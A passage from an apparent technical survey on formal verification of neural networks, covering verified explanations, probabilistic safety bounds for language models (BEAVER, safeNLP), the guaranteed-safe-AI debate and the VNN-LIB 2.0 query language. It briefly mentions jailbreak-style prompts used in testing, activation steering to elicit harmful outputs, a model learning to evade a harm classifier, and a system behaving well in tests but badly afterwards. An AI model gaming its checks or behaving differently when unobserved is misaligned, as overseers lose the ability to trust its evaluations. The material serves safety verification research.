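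Another way to save time is to free many features at once, but checking each one separately isn't enough, because changing two features together may alter the prediction even if changing either alone doesn't. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) use bound propagation to limit how much each pixel can reduce the predicted class's lead. If the lead is 1 and three pixels can reduce it by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, any two can safely vary together, but the bounds don't guarantee this for all three. Choosing as many pixels as possible within the lead is a version of the knapsack problem. Boumazouza and colleagues report the first such explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Because the bounds are loose, these explanations may contain pixels that an exact verifier would free.

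*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) considers one dangerous mistake at a time, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. Its tool, ViTaX, ranks pixels by the gradient of the wrong class's score. It then searches for the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can vary by ε without the wrong class's score reaching the predicted class's score. The gradient only sets the order, so a poor ranking makes the explanation less useful but doesn't make the guarantee false.

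ViTaX took 47 seconds per traffic sign and returned 31 features on average, compared with 26 minutes and 765 features for VeriX, an earlier tool. ViTaX returns the features that are allowed to change, so a small set means the proof covers little. A small set is a strong result for VeriX, which returns the features that must stay fixed. Wang and colleagues count ViTaX's smaller set as an advantage because it is easier to read.

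The rule against relying on the background can also be stated as a property of outputs, which requires the label to stay the same when the object's pixels are fixed and every background pixel varies by up to ε. Proving this is an ordinary robustness query over a smaller set of inputs, and it needs no assumption about what gradients mean. Someone still has to mark the background, and the proof covers the same object against a different background only if ε is large enough to turn the original background into the new one.

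## Language models: which requirements can be made formal

Requirements on language models are harder to state formally than a rule about the background pixels of a photograph, which is easy to write once someone has marked the background. This is true even of requirements everyone agrees with, such as that the model never gives harmful instructions.

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Let P be the set of prompts, and let H(y) be 1 if the answer y is harmful and 0 otherwise. The requirement then reads:

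for every prompt p in P and every answer y that the model can give to p: H(y) = 0.

If the program picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, no model satisfies this. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so every text up to the maximum length is a possible answer, including the harmful ones. A developer can avoid this by always picking the most probable token. Otherwise the requirement has to limit a probability instead:

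for every prompt p in P: the probability that H(y) = 1 is at most δ.

This version can be true, but someone still has to define P and H.

### No radius for meaning and no formula for harm

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Image verifiers limit the inputs they check to images close to one photograph, but text has no comparable measure of distance. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" are in effect the same question but share only the word "a". Conversely, adding a single word can reverse the meaning. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) give the example of "pain when straightening knee", which becomes a different medical query when "no" is added at the start.

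For H, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, list three options: a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, or human moderators. Whichever the developer chooses takes the place of harm in the formula. If D is the event that an answer really is harmful, then

Pr[D] ≤ Pr[H = 1] + Pr[D and H = 0].

A verifier can bound the first term on the right. The second term, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer that the classifier misses, has to be estimated by other means. It can grow while the first term shrinks, for example if a developer trains the model against the classifier and the model learns to phrase harmful answers in ways the classifier doesn't recognise.

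Many classifiers also take only the answer as input. "Yes" is harmless in most conversations, but not if the user has asked whether it is safe to take certain painkillers with wine. Nazeri and colleagues assume that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful. This makes the search easier, but an answer that quotes a fraudulent message and then explains how to recognise it is wrongly counted as harmful. A formula about single answers also can't detect a request for a dangerous procedure that the user has split into ten harmless-looking questions.

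Researchers have therefore verified narrower requirements, in which they replace P, H or both with something a program can work with.

### Small classifiers and regions of sentences

Some laws require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when a user asks. The reply can be a fixed sentence, so the difficult part is recognising the question. The safeNLP benchmark in the 2025 verification competition tests small networks that do this. Its designers, who include Casadio, built each query as follows:

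1. Take a sentence that asks whether the user is talking to a machine.
2. Produce variants of it, with typing errors, repeated or reordered words, and rephrasings by a language model called Vicuna.
3. Turn every variant into a point with Sentence-BERT, a network that represents a sentence as a list of numbers (its embedding). In this benchmark, each point has 30 coordinates.
4. Use the smallest box that contains all these points as the precondition.
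5. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

The benchmark has two classifiers, one for these questions and one for medical queries. Each has 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 weights, so verification is easy by current standards. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 verification queries within the limit of 20 seconds each, proving 433 and refuting 647. The classifiers failed on 60% of the boxes, even though the designers had trained them to resist attacks inside such boxes. They looked much more robust when tested by sampling with SobolBox, whose positive answers aren't proofs. It reported 795 properties as true, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to at least 362 of them.

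The verifier proves that if Sentence-BERT places a sentence in the box, the classifier labels it a question about the chatbot's identity. It does not prove that the sentence is such a question, and Sentence-BERT makes mistakes. When Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one of its versions asked whether the listener takes pleasure in having a conversation with someone, which is a different question. If that version's embedding lies in the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels it. The designers can shrink a box to exclude sentences that they know don't belong there, but not the ones they haven't thought of.

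Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, a mismatch that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. It makes a counterexample hard to interpret, because the verifier returns 30 numbers and nobody can invert Sentence-BERT to find out which sentence, if any, they represent. Some of the 647 refutations may therefore concern points that no user could produce.

A box may also miss most new ways of asking the question. A new variant lies in the box only if all 30 of its coordinates fall within the recorded ranges. If each coordinate had a 95% chance of doing so, independently of the others, only 21% of new variants would lie in the box. Larger boxes contain more sentences but are harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues found this trade-off in their experiments, but boxes built from variants both contained more sentences and were easier to verify than balls of a fixed radius around each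 sentence. They also rotate the axes to fit the points more closely. The tightest convex shape around the points would be better still, but the number of steps needed to compute it grows roughly as the number of points to the power of half the dimension. For 20 points in 30 dimensions, that is 20¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ steps.

Kaulen and colleagues suggest using such a classifier as a filter in front of a larger language model. When the filter detects the question, ordinary code can return the fixed disclosure, so the language model never has to answer. The design is sensible, but the proof covers only the filter, and the language model may still claim to be human if the filter misses a question.

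### Rules that a program can decide

A rule about the generated text needs no embedding if a program can check exactly whether the text follows it. For example, a rule might require the answer to follow a programming language's grammar or forbid certain strings. Developers can enforce many such rules during generation by assigning zero probability to every token that would break them. But anyone who downloads an open model's weights can remove this safeguard, so *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) verifies the model without it.

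For a fixed prompt, the possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. BEAVER explores this tree from the most probable text downwards. If the text is unfinished, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all its continuations. If the text is complete, the program checks the rule. At any moment, the probability that the model obeys the rule is

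- at least the total probability of the complete answers that passed the check, and
- at most 1 minus the total probability of those that failed.

In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a user asks for a command that lists all files in a folder, including hidden ones. The rule forbids any answer containing `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. BEAVER checks these answers in turn:

| Complete answer | Probability | Result | Bounds after the check |
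|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | Passes | 0.30 to 1 |
| `ls` | 0.18 | Passes | 0.48 to 1 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | Passes | 0.58 to 1 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | Fails | 0.58 to 0.91 |

The search stops after eight runs of the model, when no remaining text has a probability above the chosen tolerance of 0.08. The gap of 0.33 is the total probability of everything the search hasn't resolved. BEAVER can narrow this gap by rejecting every text as soon as `rm` or `chmod` appears, because no later token can remove a forbidden string. This lowers the upper bound to 0.83. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can reach a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model.

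The bounds are certain, but they apply to the rule, not to the user's files. `echo ~` passes although it doesn't list the folder. If the program only searches for the letters "rm", it forbids `ls --format=long`, which is harmless, and allows `find . -delete`, which deletes everything in the folder. A better rule could cover more commands, but Wadhwa and colleagues point out that no program can decide in general whether code is secure. They also accept that harm has no complete formal definition, so every guarantee holds only relative to the chosen rule.

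Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three rules. The model must not reveal any of 3,294 email addresses from the leaked Enron archive, must not write C or C++ code that matches a list of insecure patterns, and must not write text that the classifier Detoxify scores as toxic. Detoxify is itself a neural network, so the last rule is decidable only in the sense that a program can run the classifier. They used 300 prompts for each rule, each combining a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. They call a prompt safe if the model provably obeys the rule with a probability of at least 90%, risky if the probability is provably lower, and open if the bounds prove neither.

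| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER took about two minutes to verify a prompt. It can prove properties of a network with 70 billion parameters, whereas networks with a few million are already difficult for image verifiers. It does this by fixing the prompt, running the model and adding up the output probabilities, without analyzing the network's internals. The model's size therefore affects only the compute needed for each run.

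The number of possible answers limits the method. Answers in these two tests could have at most 32 tokens, about two dozen words, yet the average bounds for Qwen3 4B on toxicity were still 68% and 91%, which leaves over a fifth of the probability unresolved. A prompt can also count as "safe" and still produce a forbidden answer one time in ten. A company that answers a million such prompts a day would want a limit closer to one in a million, and BEAVER would have to resolve almost the entire tree to prove it.

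BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity as a method based on sampling, but the sampling method also had to reach certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct answers it drew. An ordinary statistical estimate takes much less computation than this. If about 70% of a model's answers break the rule, as was typical for Gemma 3, a sample of 20 answers would contain about 14 violations. That would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 45%, using roughly as many runs of the model as BEAVER needed. BEAVER's advantage for such prompts is that its result has no statistical error and is the same every time.

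Sampling does worse when violations are rare. Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability that makes no approximation for small samples. If n answers contain no violation, the upper end of the interval at confidence 1 − α is

1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

For 1,000 answers and 99% confidence, this is 0.53%. The lower end is 0, so the sample can't show that the model ever misbehaves on this prompt. In their example, the same prompt produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at a temperature of 1. (A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely.)

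One method for finding rare violations searches the same tree as BEAVER in a different order. It averages the network's internal activations over some harmful answers, subtracts the average over harmless ones, and shifts the activations in the resulting direction as the model writes, which makes it produce more harmful text than usual. The method then adds up the probabilities that the unmodified model assigns to the harmful answers it found. This sum is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer even if the direction was badly chosen, since a poor search only makes the sum smaller. The bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe, because a bound of zero may mean either that the model is harmless or that the search failed.

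Developers often judge a reasoning model by the reasoning it writes before it answers. Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER to test whether secure code in the reasoning leads to secure code in the final answer. For two open models, they sampled chains of reasoning in which the drafted code passed the security rule, then bounded the probability that the final answer would pass too. The final answer was provably risky after 22% of these chains for one model and 49% for the other, and a specification that constrained only the reasoning would have missed this.

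### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

All these bounds hold for one prompt. To say something about prompts that nobody has tried, one can define a probability distribution over prompts and draw a sample from it. The property is then

the probability that a prompt drawn from 𝒟 is risky is at least q,

where 𝒟 is the distribution. BEAVER decides for each sampled prompt whether it is provably risky, and a Clopper–Pearson interval turns the count into a value for q. Open prompts count as not risky, so q errs on the low side.

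On toxicity, for instance, 54 of the 300 prompts (18%) were risky for Qwen3 4B, which gives q = 14% with 95% confidence. For the Gemma, Llama and Qwen2.5 models, q was between 83% and 90%. For every model, q was at least 27% on insecure code and at least 42% on the Enron addresses. The confidence level applies to the sampling, so if Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the whole procedure many times, the interval would miss the true value in at most 5% of cases.

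Such certificates existed before BEAVER for requirements that compare answers or check facts. Wadhwa and colleagues cite two by Chaudhary and colleagues from 2024. The first, for bias, takes a set of prompts that differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender, puts the same randomly drawn prefix before each, and bounds the probability that the set of answers is unbiased. This resembles individual fairness for the credit models, except that a bias detector has to compare free text instead of two scores. The second, for knowledge, generates questions from a graph of linked facts and bounds the probability that the model answers correctly, which avoids the need to define harm. Both rely on sampled answers, whereas BEAVER bounds the model's behaviour on each prompt with certainty and uses statistics only for the choice of prompts.

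The guarantee holds only for prompts drawn from 𝒟. In the BEAVER experiments, 𝒟 combines requests from standard tests with a bank of known adversarial instructions, so q doesn't describe ordinary users, who rarely write such instructions. It doesn't describe an attacker either, because attackers don't draw prompts at random. If a developer samples 300 prompts and proves every one of them safe, then with 95% confidence, at most 1.2% of the prompts in 𝒟 are unsafe. If 𝒟 contains a million prompts, up to 12,000 could still be unsafe, and an attacker needs only one. The attacker may also use a prompt that isn't in 𝒟.

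A certificate is more useful for comparing models, or versions of one model, if everyone uses the same distribution. Anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation. Outsiders usually can't repeat it for a model that is available only through a company's servers, because BEAVER requires next-token probabilities.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

None of these substitutes comes close to "never gives harmful instructions". Some researchers conclude that text is the wrong place to define harm. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose to define it by its effects on the world. Their framework has three parts:

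- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or a proved limit on the probability that it doesn't.

This extends Seshia and colleagues' argument about the emergency brake, where the distance to an obstacle is easier to specify than the content of an image. Seshia also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

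Under the proposal, a large language model can suggest a plan, a design or the program for a controller, and a much simpler checker accepts the suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof. Nobody has to verify the model itself. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one is routine and doesn't require trusting the system that wrote it. Supporters consider this the main advantage over testing, because a capable system might behave well in every test and badly afterwards, but it can't make an invalid proof pass a correct checker. The British research agency ARIA has funded a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea, with Dalrymple as its director. In the programme's design, people and AI systems build the world model together, and a "gatekeeper" lets an AI system act only within limits proved safe.

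Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues give a small example with all three parts in *Vehicle*. A car drives along a straight road six metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. A network reads the car's distance from the centre line and changes its sideways velocity. The world model assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 in each time step and that the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The safety specification is that the car never leaves the road.

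The network's own specification covers two readings, the current one r and the previous one r′. If both are less than 3.25 metres from the centre, the output c must satisfy

|c + 2r − r′| < 1.25.

It isn't obvious where this formula comes from, but it follows from the motion of the car. Let p be the car's current position and p′ its previous one. Without any change in wind or steering, the car would repeat its last movement and end up at 2p − p′. The network adds c, and the wind adds a change d:

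next position = 2p − p′ + c + d.

The sensor errors change 2r − r′ by at most 0.75, and d is at most 1. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is half the width of the road. The next reading is then less than 3.25 metres from the centre, and the same argument applies again.

Daggitt and colleagues prove the part about the car's motion in Agda, a general program for checking mathematical proofs, and use Marabou to verify the network. Neither tool could easily do both, because the largest networks that anyone had verified entirely in a general proof checker had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers handle far larger ones but can't verify the program around the network. The network also receives its readings on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of in metres. Their language, Vehicle, automatically converts the specification from one scale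 to the other, so nobody has to write two versions that might disagree. They call the general difficulty of connecting the two proofs the "embedding gap". A simple formula closes the gap for a position in metres, but no such formula exists for a sentence.

### What the sceptics doubt

In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for deducing what will happen to a real person or city. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that advocates of guaranteed safe AI pay them so little attention. His point is most convincing for the dangers people worry about most, such as engineered diseases and mass manipulation,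 because these depend on bodies and minds that nobody can model in detail.

Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. Daggitt and colleagues only assumed a limit on how fast the wind can change, without predicting the wind itself, much as the controller proofs limit disturbances. Engineers similarly design bridges with a margin for loads they can't predict. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow world models that leave some things uncertain, and they accept limits on probability where certainty isn't possible. If the wind exceeds the assumed limit, a monitor can detect this and switch to a simple backup system.

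This reply works well for the car, because a wider margin for wind only takes away some of the car's freedom to move. It works badly for "never gives harmful instructions". To define harm by its effects, the world model has to include the person who reads the answer, and no detailed model of that person exists. A cautious model would have to assume that the reader might do anything with the information, including the worst thing possible. Almost any useful fact about chemistry, medicine or computers can help someone cause harm, so under this model the AI system could satisfy the specification only by refusing to answer.

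Supporters can accept this and restrict the proposal to tasks with a good world model, such as running part of an electricity grid. They hope AI systems will help build better models and so extend the range of such tasks. Dickson doubts this help will come before the dangerous systems do. The disagreement is then more about how much of the benefit of AI lies in areas where people can write a trustworthy world model, and whether companies would hold back general assistants that have no formal guarantee. It is less about what a proof can establish.

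The technical work since 2025 partly supports each side. Daggitt and colleagues have shown that a proof about a network and a proof about its surroundings can be combined without a gap, but their example is a straight road with one car on it. BEAVER's bounds apply to models with tens of billions of parameters, but only for short answers and rules such as a list of email addresses. Nazeri and colleagues, including Alessandro Abate, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, proved a lower bound on the probability of harm. This is the kind of statement the proposal requires, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. Neither BEAVER nor the work by Nazeri and colleagues includes a model of what happens after someone reads the answer.

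The two positions are partly compatible. For example, a developer could plausibly prove that the software controlling a DNA synthesis machine makes only sequences from an approved list, because a program can decide whether a sequence is on the list. That proof can't establish that every sequence on the list is harmless in a human body, which biologists would have to assess.

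## VNN-LIB 2.0: what the standard query language can state

A verifier can check a requirement only if it is written in a format the verifier can read. If every verifier had its own format, trying a second one would mean writing everything again, and the two versions might differ. Most developers therefore use two shared formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the specification.

### A query in version 1.0

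VNN-LIB 1.0 took its notation from SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose solvers such as Z3. For the small network from the introduction, the requirement that y stay above −0.75 on the unit square looks like this:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (<= Y0 -0.75))
```

Operators come before their arguments, so `(<= 0.0 X0)` means 0 ≤ X0. Names starting with X are the network's inputs and names starting with Y are its outputs, both numbered from zero. The file describes a counterexample, so its first two lines copy the precondition and its last line negates the postcondition. If no input fits this description, the requirement is proved.

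This convention makes two mistakes easy. If someone forgets the negation, the verifier returns an ordinary input as a "counterexample", which is easy to notice. A typing error that makes the input ranges contradictory, such as X0 ≥ 1 and X0 ≤ 0, is harder to notice. No input satisfies both constraints, so the verifier correctly reports that there is no counterexample, and the requirement counts as proved although it covers no inputs. One safeguard is to run the query without its last line and check that the verifier finds an input.

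### The competition's rules and benchmarks

VNN-COMP, the annual competition, has used VNN-LIB since its second edition in 2021. Research groups and companies propose benchmarks, each a set of related queries. Each query comes with an ONNX file and a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark may total at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented servers of equal cost, and each team chooses between machines with and without a graphics processor. A tool's score on a benchmark is its points as a fraction of the best tool's points, so a benchmark with 21 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. Since 2025, tools have earned no extra points for answering faster within the time limit.

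A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and otherwise it goes into an extended track. Kaulen and colleagues list 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks for 2025. The networks have between 100 and 138 million weights, and between one and 1.2 million inputs. Besides the aircraft, images and controllers of earlier sections, the benchmarks cover several less familiar uses:

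| Benchmark | What the networks do | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys | Locate records in a database, estimate the size of search results, choose video quality | Limited error; larger inputs give larger outputs |
| Collins RUL | Predict how long an aircraft component will last | Robustness, monotonicity and plausible ranges |
| ml4acopf | Predict settings for a power grid | Only small violations of the grid's physical and technical limits |

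Some of these problems didn't fit version 1.0 or the tools that read it, so the proposers changed the networks. The power-grid requirements contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks. The proposers added the formulas to the network as extra operations, so the query only has to limit their result. In the taxiway benchmark, the permitted range for the steering command depends on the input, so they added a connection that carries the input straight to the output.

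These two changes leave the original prediction intact, but for the database index, the proposers replaced the model itself. The original is a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Verifiers couldn't handle this switch conveniently, so the proposers trained a single larger network to do the same job, and a proof about that network doesn't apply to the tree.

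### Four faults

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, identify four faults in version 1.0, including the lack of an exact grammar. Developers therefore wrote their own parsers, which accepted slightly different files. It is also unclear what version 1.0 could express. According to Ladner and colleagues, it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, but Roy and colleagues write that the new version has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. They could both be right if they are describing different tools.

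Version 1.0 also assumed a single network with one input tensor and one output tensor. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into one ONNX file. The verifier then couldn't reuse the bounds it had computed for one network when it analysed the other, and the file it checked was not the one the developer would deploy.

The third fault was that version 1.0 did not let users specify whether they meant exact real numbers or the rounded ones that a computer uses.

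Finally, no formal rule defined the exact mathematical problem that a file represented. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier interprets queries correctly or that a program generates the right queries.

### Monotonicity as a complete query

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, together with parsers for several programming languages. A file now starts with the version number, then declares one or more networks and ends with the assertions. The rule that y must not decrease as x₁ grows requires two copies of the small network, as for individual fairness:

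```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= U[0] 0.0) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
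```

The network f takes a list X of two numbers and returns a list Y of one number. Indices start at zero, so X[0] is x₁ and X[1] is x₂. The line `(equal-to f)` means both declarations refer to the same ONNX file. The assertions describe two points in the unit square with the same x₂. The second point has an x₁ at least as large as the first's but a lower output.

The violation from the section on monotonicity, with X = (0.2, 0) and U = (0.4, 0), fits this description, so a verifier can return it as a counterexample.

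To check x₂ instead, one exchanges the roles of the two inputs. The network is monotone in x₂, so there is no counterexample, but a verifier that splits only the inputs may still fail to prove it. As with the borderline requirement y ≥ −0.5 in the introduction, the rule holds with nothing to spare, here wherever the two points coincide. The user can replace the last line by

```
(assert (> Y[0] (+ V[0] 0.001)))
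```

and accept a proof that the output never falls by more than 0.001.

### Copies, variants and number types

A verifier that knows two declarations refer to one file can share its bounds between them. Another keyword, `isomorphic-to`, declares that two files contain the same graph of operations with possibly different weights. This suits a comparison between a network and its retrained or quantised version. (Quantisation stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time.)

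Some of these comparisons are harder to state because the language doesn't convert between number types. An assertion can't compare a 32-bit output with a 16-bit one, even though every 16-bit floating-point number is also a 32-bit one. If the two networks use different types for their inputs and outputs, the user can declare everything as `real`, but the verifier is then allowed to ignore rounding, which is part of what quantisation changes.

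Type checking catches some errors before the verifier starts, such as an index outside the declared list or the constant 0.5 in a comparison with a whole-number variable. It doesn't detect contradictory bounds on an input, because each inequality is well formed by itself.

### A meaning that depends on the model format

An SMT-LIB file contains the whole problem. A VNN-LIB file contains only half of it, because the network is in a separate ONNX file. Roughly, the query has a solution for the networks M if

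there are inputs X such that every assertion holds for X and M(X).

M(X) stands for all the values that the networks compute from X, so the formula is only as precise as the definition of those values. ONNX keeps changing and has no formal definition of what its models compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write a definition for part of ONNX, but as of 2026 the group hadn't announced a release date.

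Roy and colleagues therefore define what a query means without committing to ONNX. They list what a model format must supply, including its number types, a way to refer to the values inside a model, and the function each model computes. They call this list a network theory. If a future version of ONNX adds a number type, someone has to update the theory, but VNN-LIB stays the same. In principle, the same language could describe properties of PyTorch models.

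The drawback is that the exact meaning of a query is not settled until someone supplies a full theory for ONNX. Roy and colleagues could still check that their own definitions are consistent with each other. They wrote the definitions in Agda, the proof checker that Daggitt and colleagues used for the car in a crosswind, and published the result as *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026).

### The range of the language

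Assertions can compare expressions built from constants, variables, addition, subtraction and multiplication, and can join these comparisons with "and" and "or". The table shows how such assertions cover requirements from earlier sections.

| Requirement | In version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories; same label throughout a box of images | One network and linear comparisons |
| Monotonicity, individual fairness, global robustness | Copies of one network |
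| A compressed model agrees with the original | Two networks |
| Same label within a given straight-line distance | One network and products of variables |
| Confidence above a threshold; rotated images | Exponentials or sines have to be part of the network |
| Limits on the gradient | The gradient has to be a network |
| A safe command exists in every state | Only in special cases |
| Equal approval rates for two groups | Not possible |

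VNN-LIB 2.0 can't express the property in the last row because the language has no probabilities. It also can't describe an unlimited stretch of time, though a user can cover a fixed number of steps, such as five, by declaring one copy of the controller for each.

Multiplication makes many nonlinear requirements possible. For example, the inputs within a straight-line distance of 0.1 from the origin satisfy

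```
(assert (<= (+ (* X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])) 0.01))
```

Verifiers that accept only flat-sided preconditions must enclose this disc in a square, which isn't much larger. But for an image of 3,072 numbers, the corners of the enclosing box are 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

Nonlinear conditions on the outputs cause a similar problem. A verifier can treat a linear condition as one more layer of weights and bound a single number, but a product of two outputs requires additional approximation. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues studied such conditions in 2019. One of their networks predicted the motion of a physical system and had to respect conservation of energy, which is a nonlinear condition because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed. They replaced each nonlinear condition with a looser convex one. If the looser version has no counterexample, neither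 does the original, but a counterexample to the looser version may not be a counterexample to the original.

### Values inside the network

A query can also refer to values in hidden layers. In the small network, suppose the ONNX file uses the name "h2" for the output of the second ReLU. The user adds a line to the declaration of f, between the input and the output, and then uses the new variable like any other:

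```
(declare-hidden H real [1] "h2")

(assert (>= H[0] 0.8))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.7))
```

Together with the usual input ranges, this describes an input for which h₂ is at least 0.8 and y is above 0.7. No such input exists, because y never exceeds 0.6 when h₂ is that large. The activation patterns that Geng and colleagues use as preconditions for image classifiers can be written this way. Such queries are fragile because they must use the hidden variable's name from the ONNX file, and that name may change when a developer exports the network again. Inputs and outputs can have any names, since VNN-LIB matches them by order.

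Another possible use is circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that produces a behaviour without help from the rest. Researchers test a candidate circuit by switching off the rest of the network and comparing the outputs. A hidden variable can't switch anything off, because asserting that H[0] is 0 only selects inputs for which h₂ is already 0, namely those with x₁ ≤ x₂.

The user can instead create a second ONNX file in which h₂'s outgoing weight is 0, and declare the two networks isomorphic. The query then describes one input for which their outputs differ by more than a tolerance. In the small network, the difference is h₂, which reaches 1 at (1, 0). The part that contains only h₁ therefore fails this test for any tolerance below 1.

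### "For every x there is a y"

A query describes inputs that would violate a requirement, and the verifier searches for them. This works for any requirement about all inputs or all pairs of inputs. It doesn't work for a requirement that combines "for every" with "there is", since VNN-LIB has no quantifiers.

An example is the barrier condition that Vertovec and colleagues checked, which requires every state to have at least one safe command. A counterexample is a state where every permitted command fails, so describing it again requires "every". The best command in their systems is always at one of its limits, so two assertions are enough for the cart: that full force to the left fails, and that full force to the right fails.

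Without such a shortcut, the user can supply a controller that picks the command and have the verifier check that its choice is always safe. This requirement is stricter, so if the proof fails, a safe command may still exist that the controller didn't choose.

### Gradients without a derivative operator

The published grammar has no operator for derivatives. Roy and colleagues mention that they have received a proposal to add support for them. Until then, a user can export the gradient calculation as a separate ONNX file. For the slope of y in x₁ in the small network, this file computes

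g(x₁, x₂) = 2s₁ − s₂,

where s₁ is 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 and s₂ is 1 if x₁ > x₂, and each is otherwise 0. The monotonicity query then needs only one network:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network g
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output G real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (< G[0] 0.0))
```

The point (0.2, 0) is a counterexample, since the slope there is −1.

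This query does not connect g to the original network. If a developer retrains the network and forgets to export the gradient again, the verifier proves a property of the old version without warning. The verifier must also support step functions like s₁ and s₂, and at a kink g returns a single number that may not be a true slope. α,β-CROWN can avoid the separate export by building the gradient calculation from the network itself, but Li and colleagues request this in the tool's own code rather than in a VNN-LIB file.

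For monotonicity, the query with two copies of the network is usually the safer choice. The residual of a physics-informed network is harder to write without derivatives, because the differential equation itself contains them.

### Vehicle

Vehicle, the language that Daggitt and colleagues used for the car in a crosswind, has quantifiers, so a user can write the monotonicity rule for a network f in almost ordinary mathematical notation, beginning with "for all x and x′".

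The compiler then does what the author of a VNN-LIB file does by hand. It checks the types, negates the rule, gives each use of f its own input and output variables, and splits the result into queries that the verifier can handle. Afterwards it combines the verifier's answers into a verdict on the original rule. Automating these steps removes the risk that someone forgets the negation.

The quantifiers don't make the verifier more powerful. Vehicle can also express "for every x there is a y", but its compiler rejects that rule because it can't turn it into a query.

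Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* lists Marabou as the supported verifier. auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN uses to compute bounds, is among those under consideration. Marabou wasn't among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, so a Vehicle user can't simply switch to the winning tool. A common language is meant partly to remove this dependence on one verifier. If Vehicle's compiler wrote VNN-LIB 2.0 files, its users could try any verifier that reads them.

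### Real numbers and the numbers in a computer

A proof can be correct for real numbers and wrong for the network that runs. Many networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits. Between 16,777,216 (which is 2²⁴) and twice that value, only even numbers can be represented. Consider the network

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216, for x between 0.5 and 1.

Over the real numbers, y equals x, so the requirement y > 0.25 holds. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum rounds back to 16,777,216, so y is 0 and the network violates the requirement for every x in the range. A verifier that calculates with 64-bit numbers would still prove the requirement.

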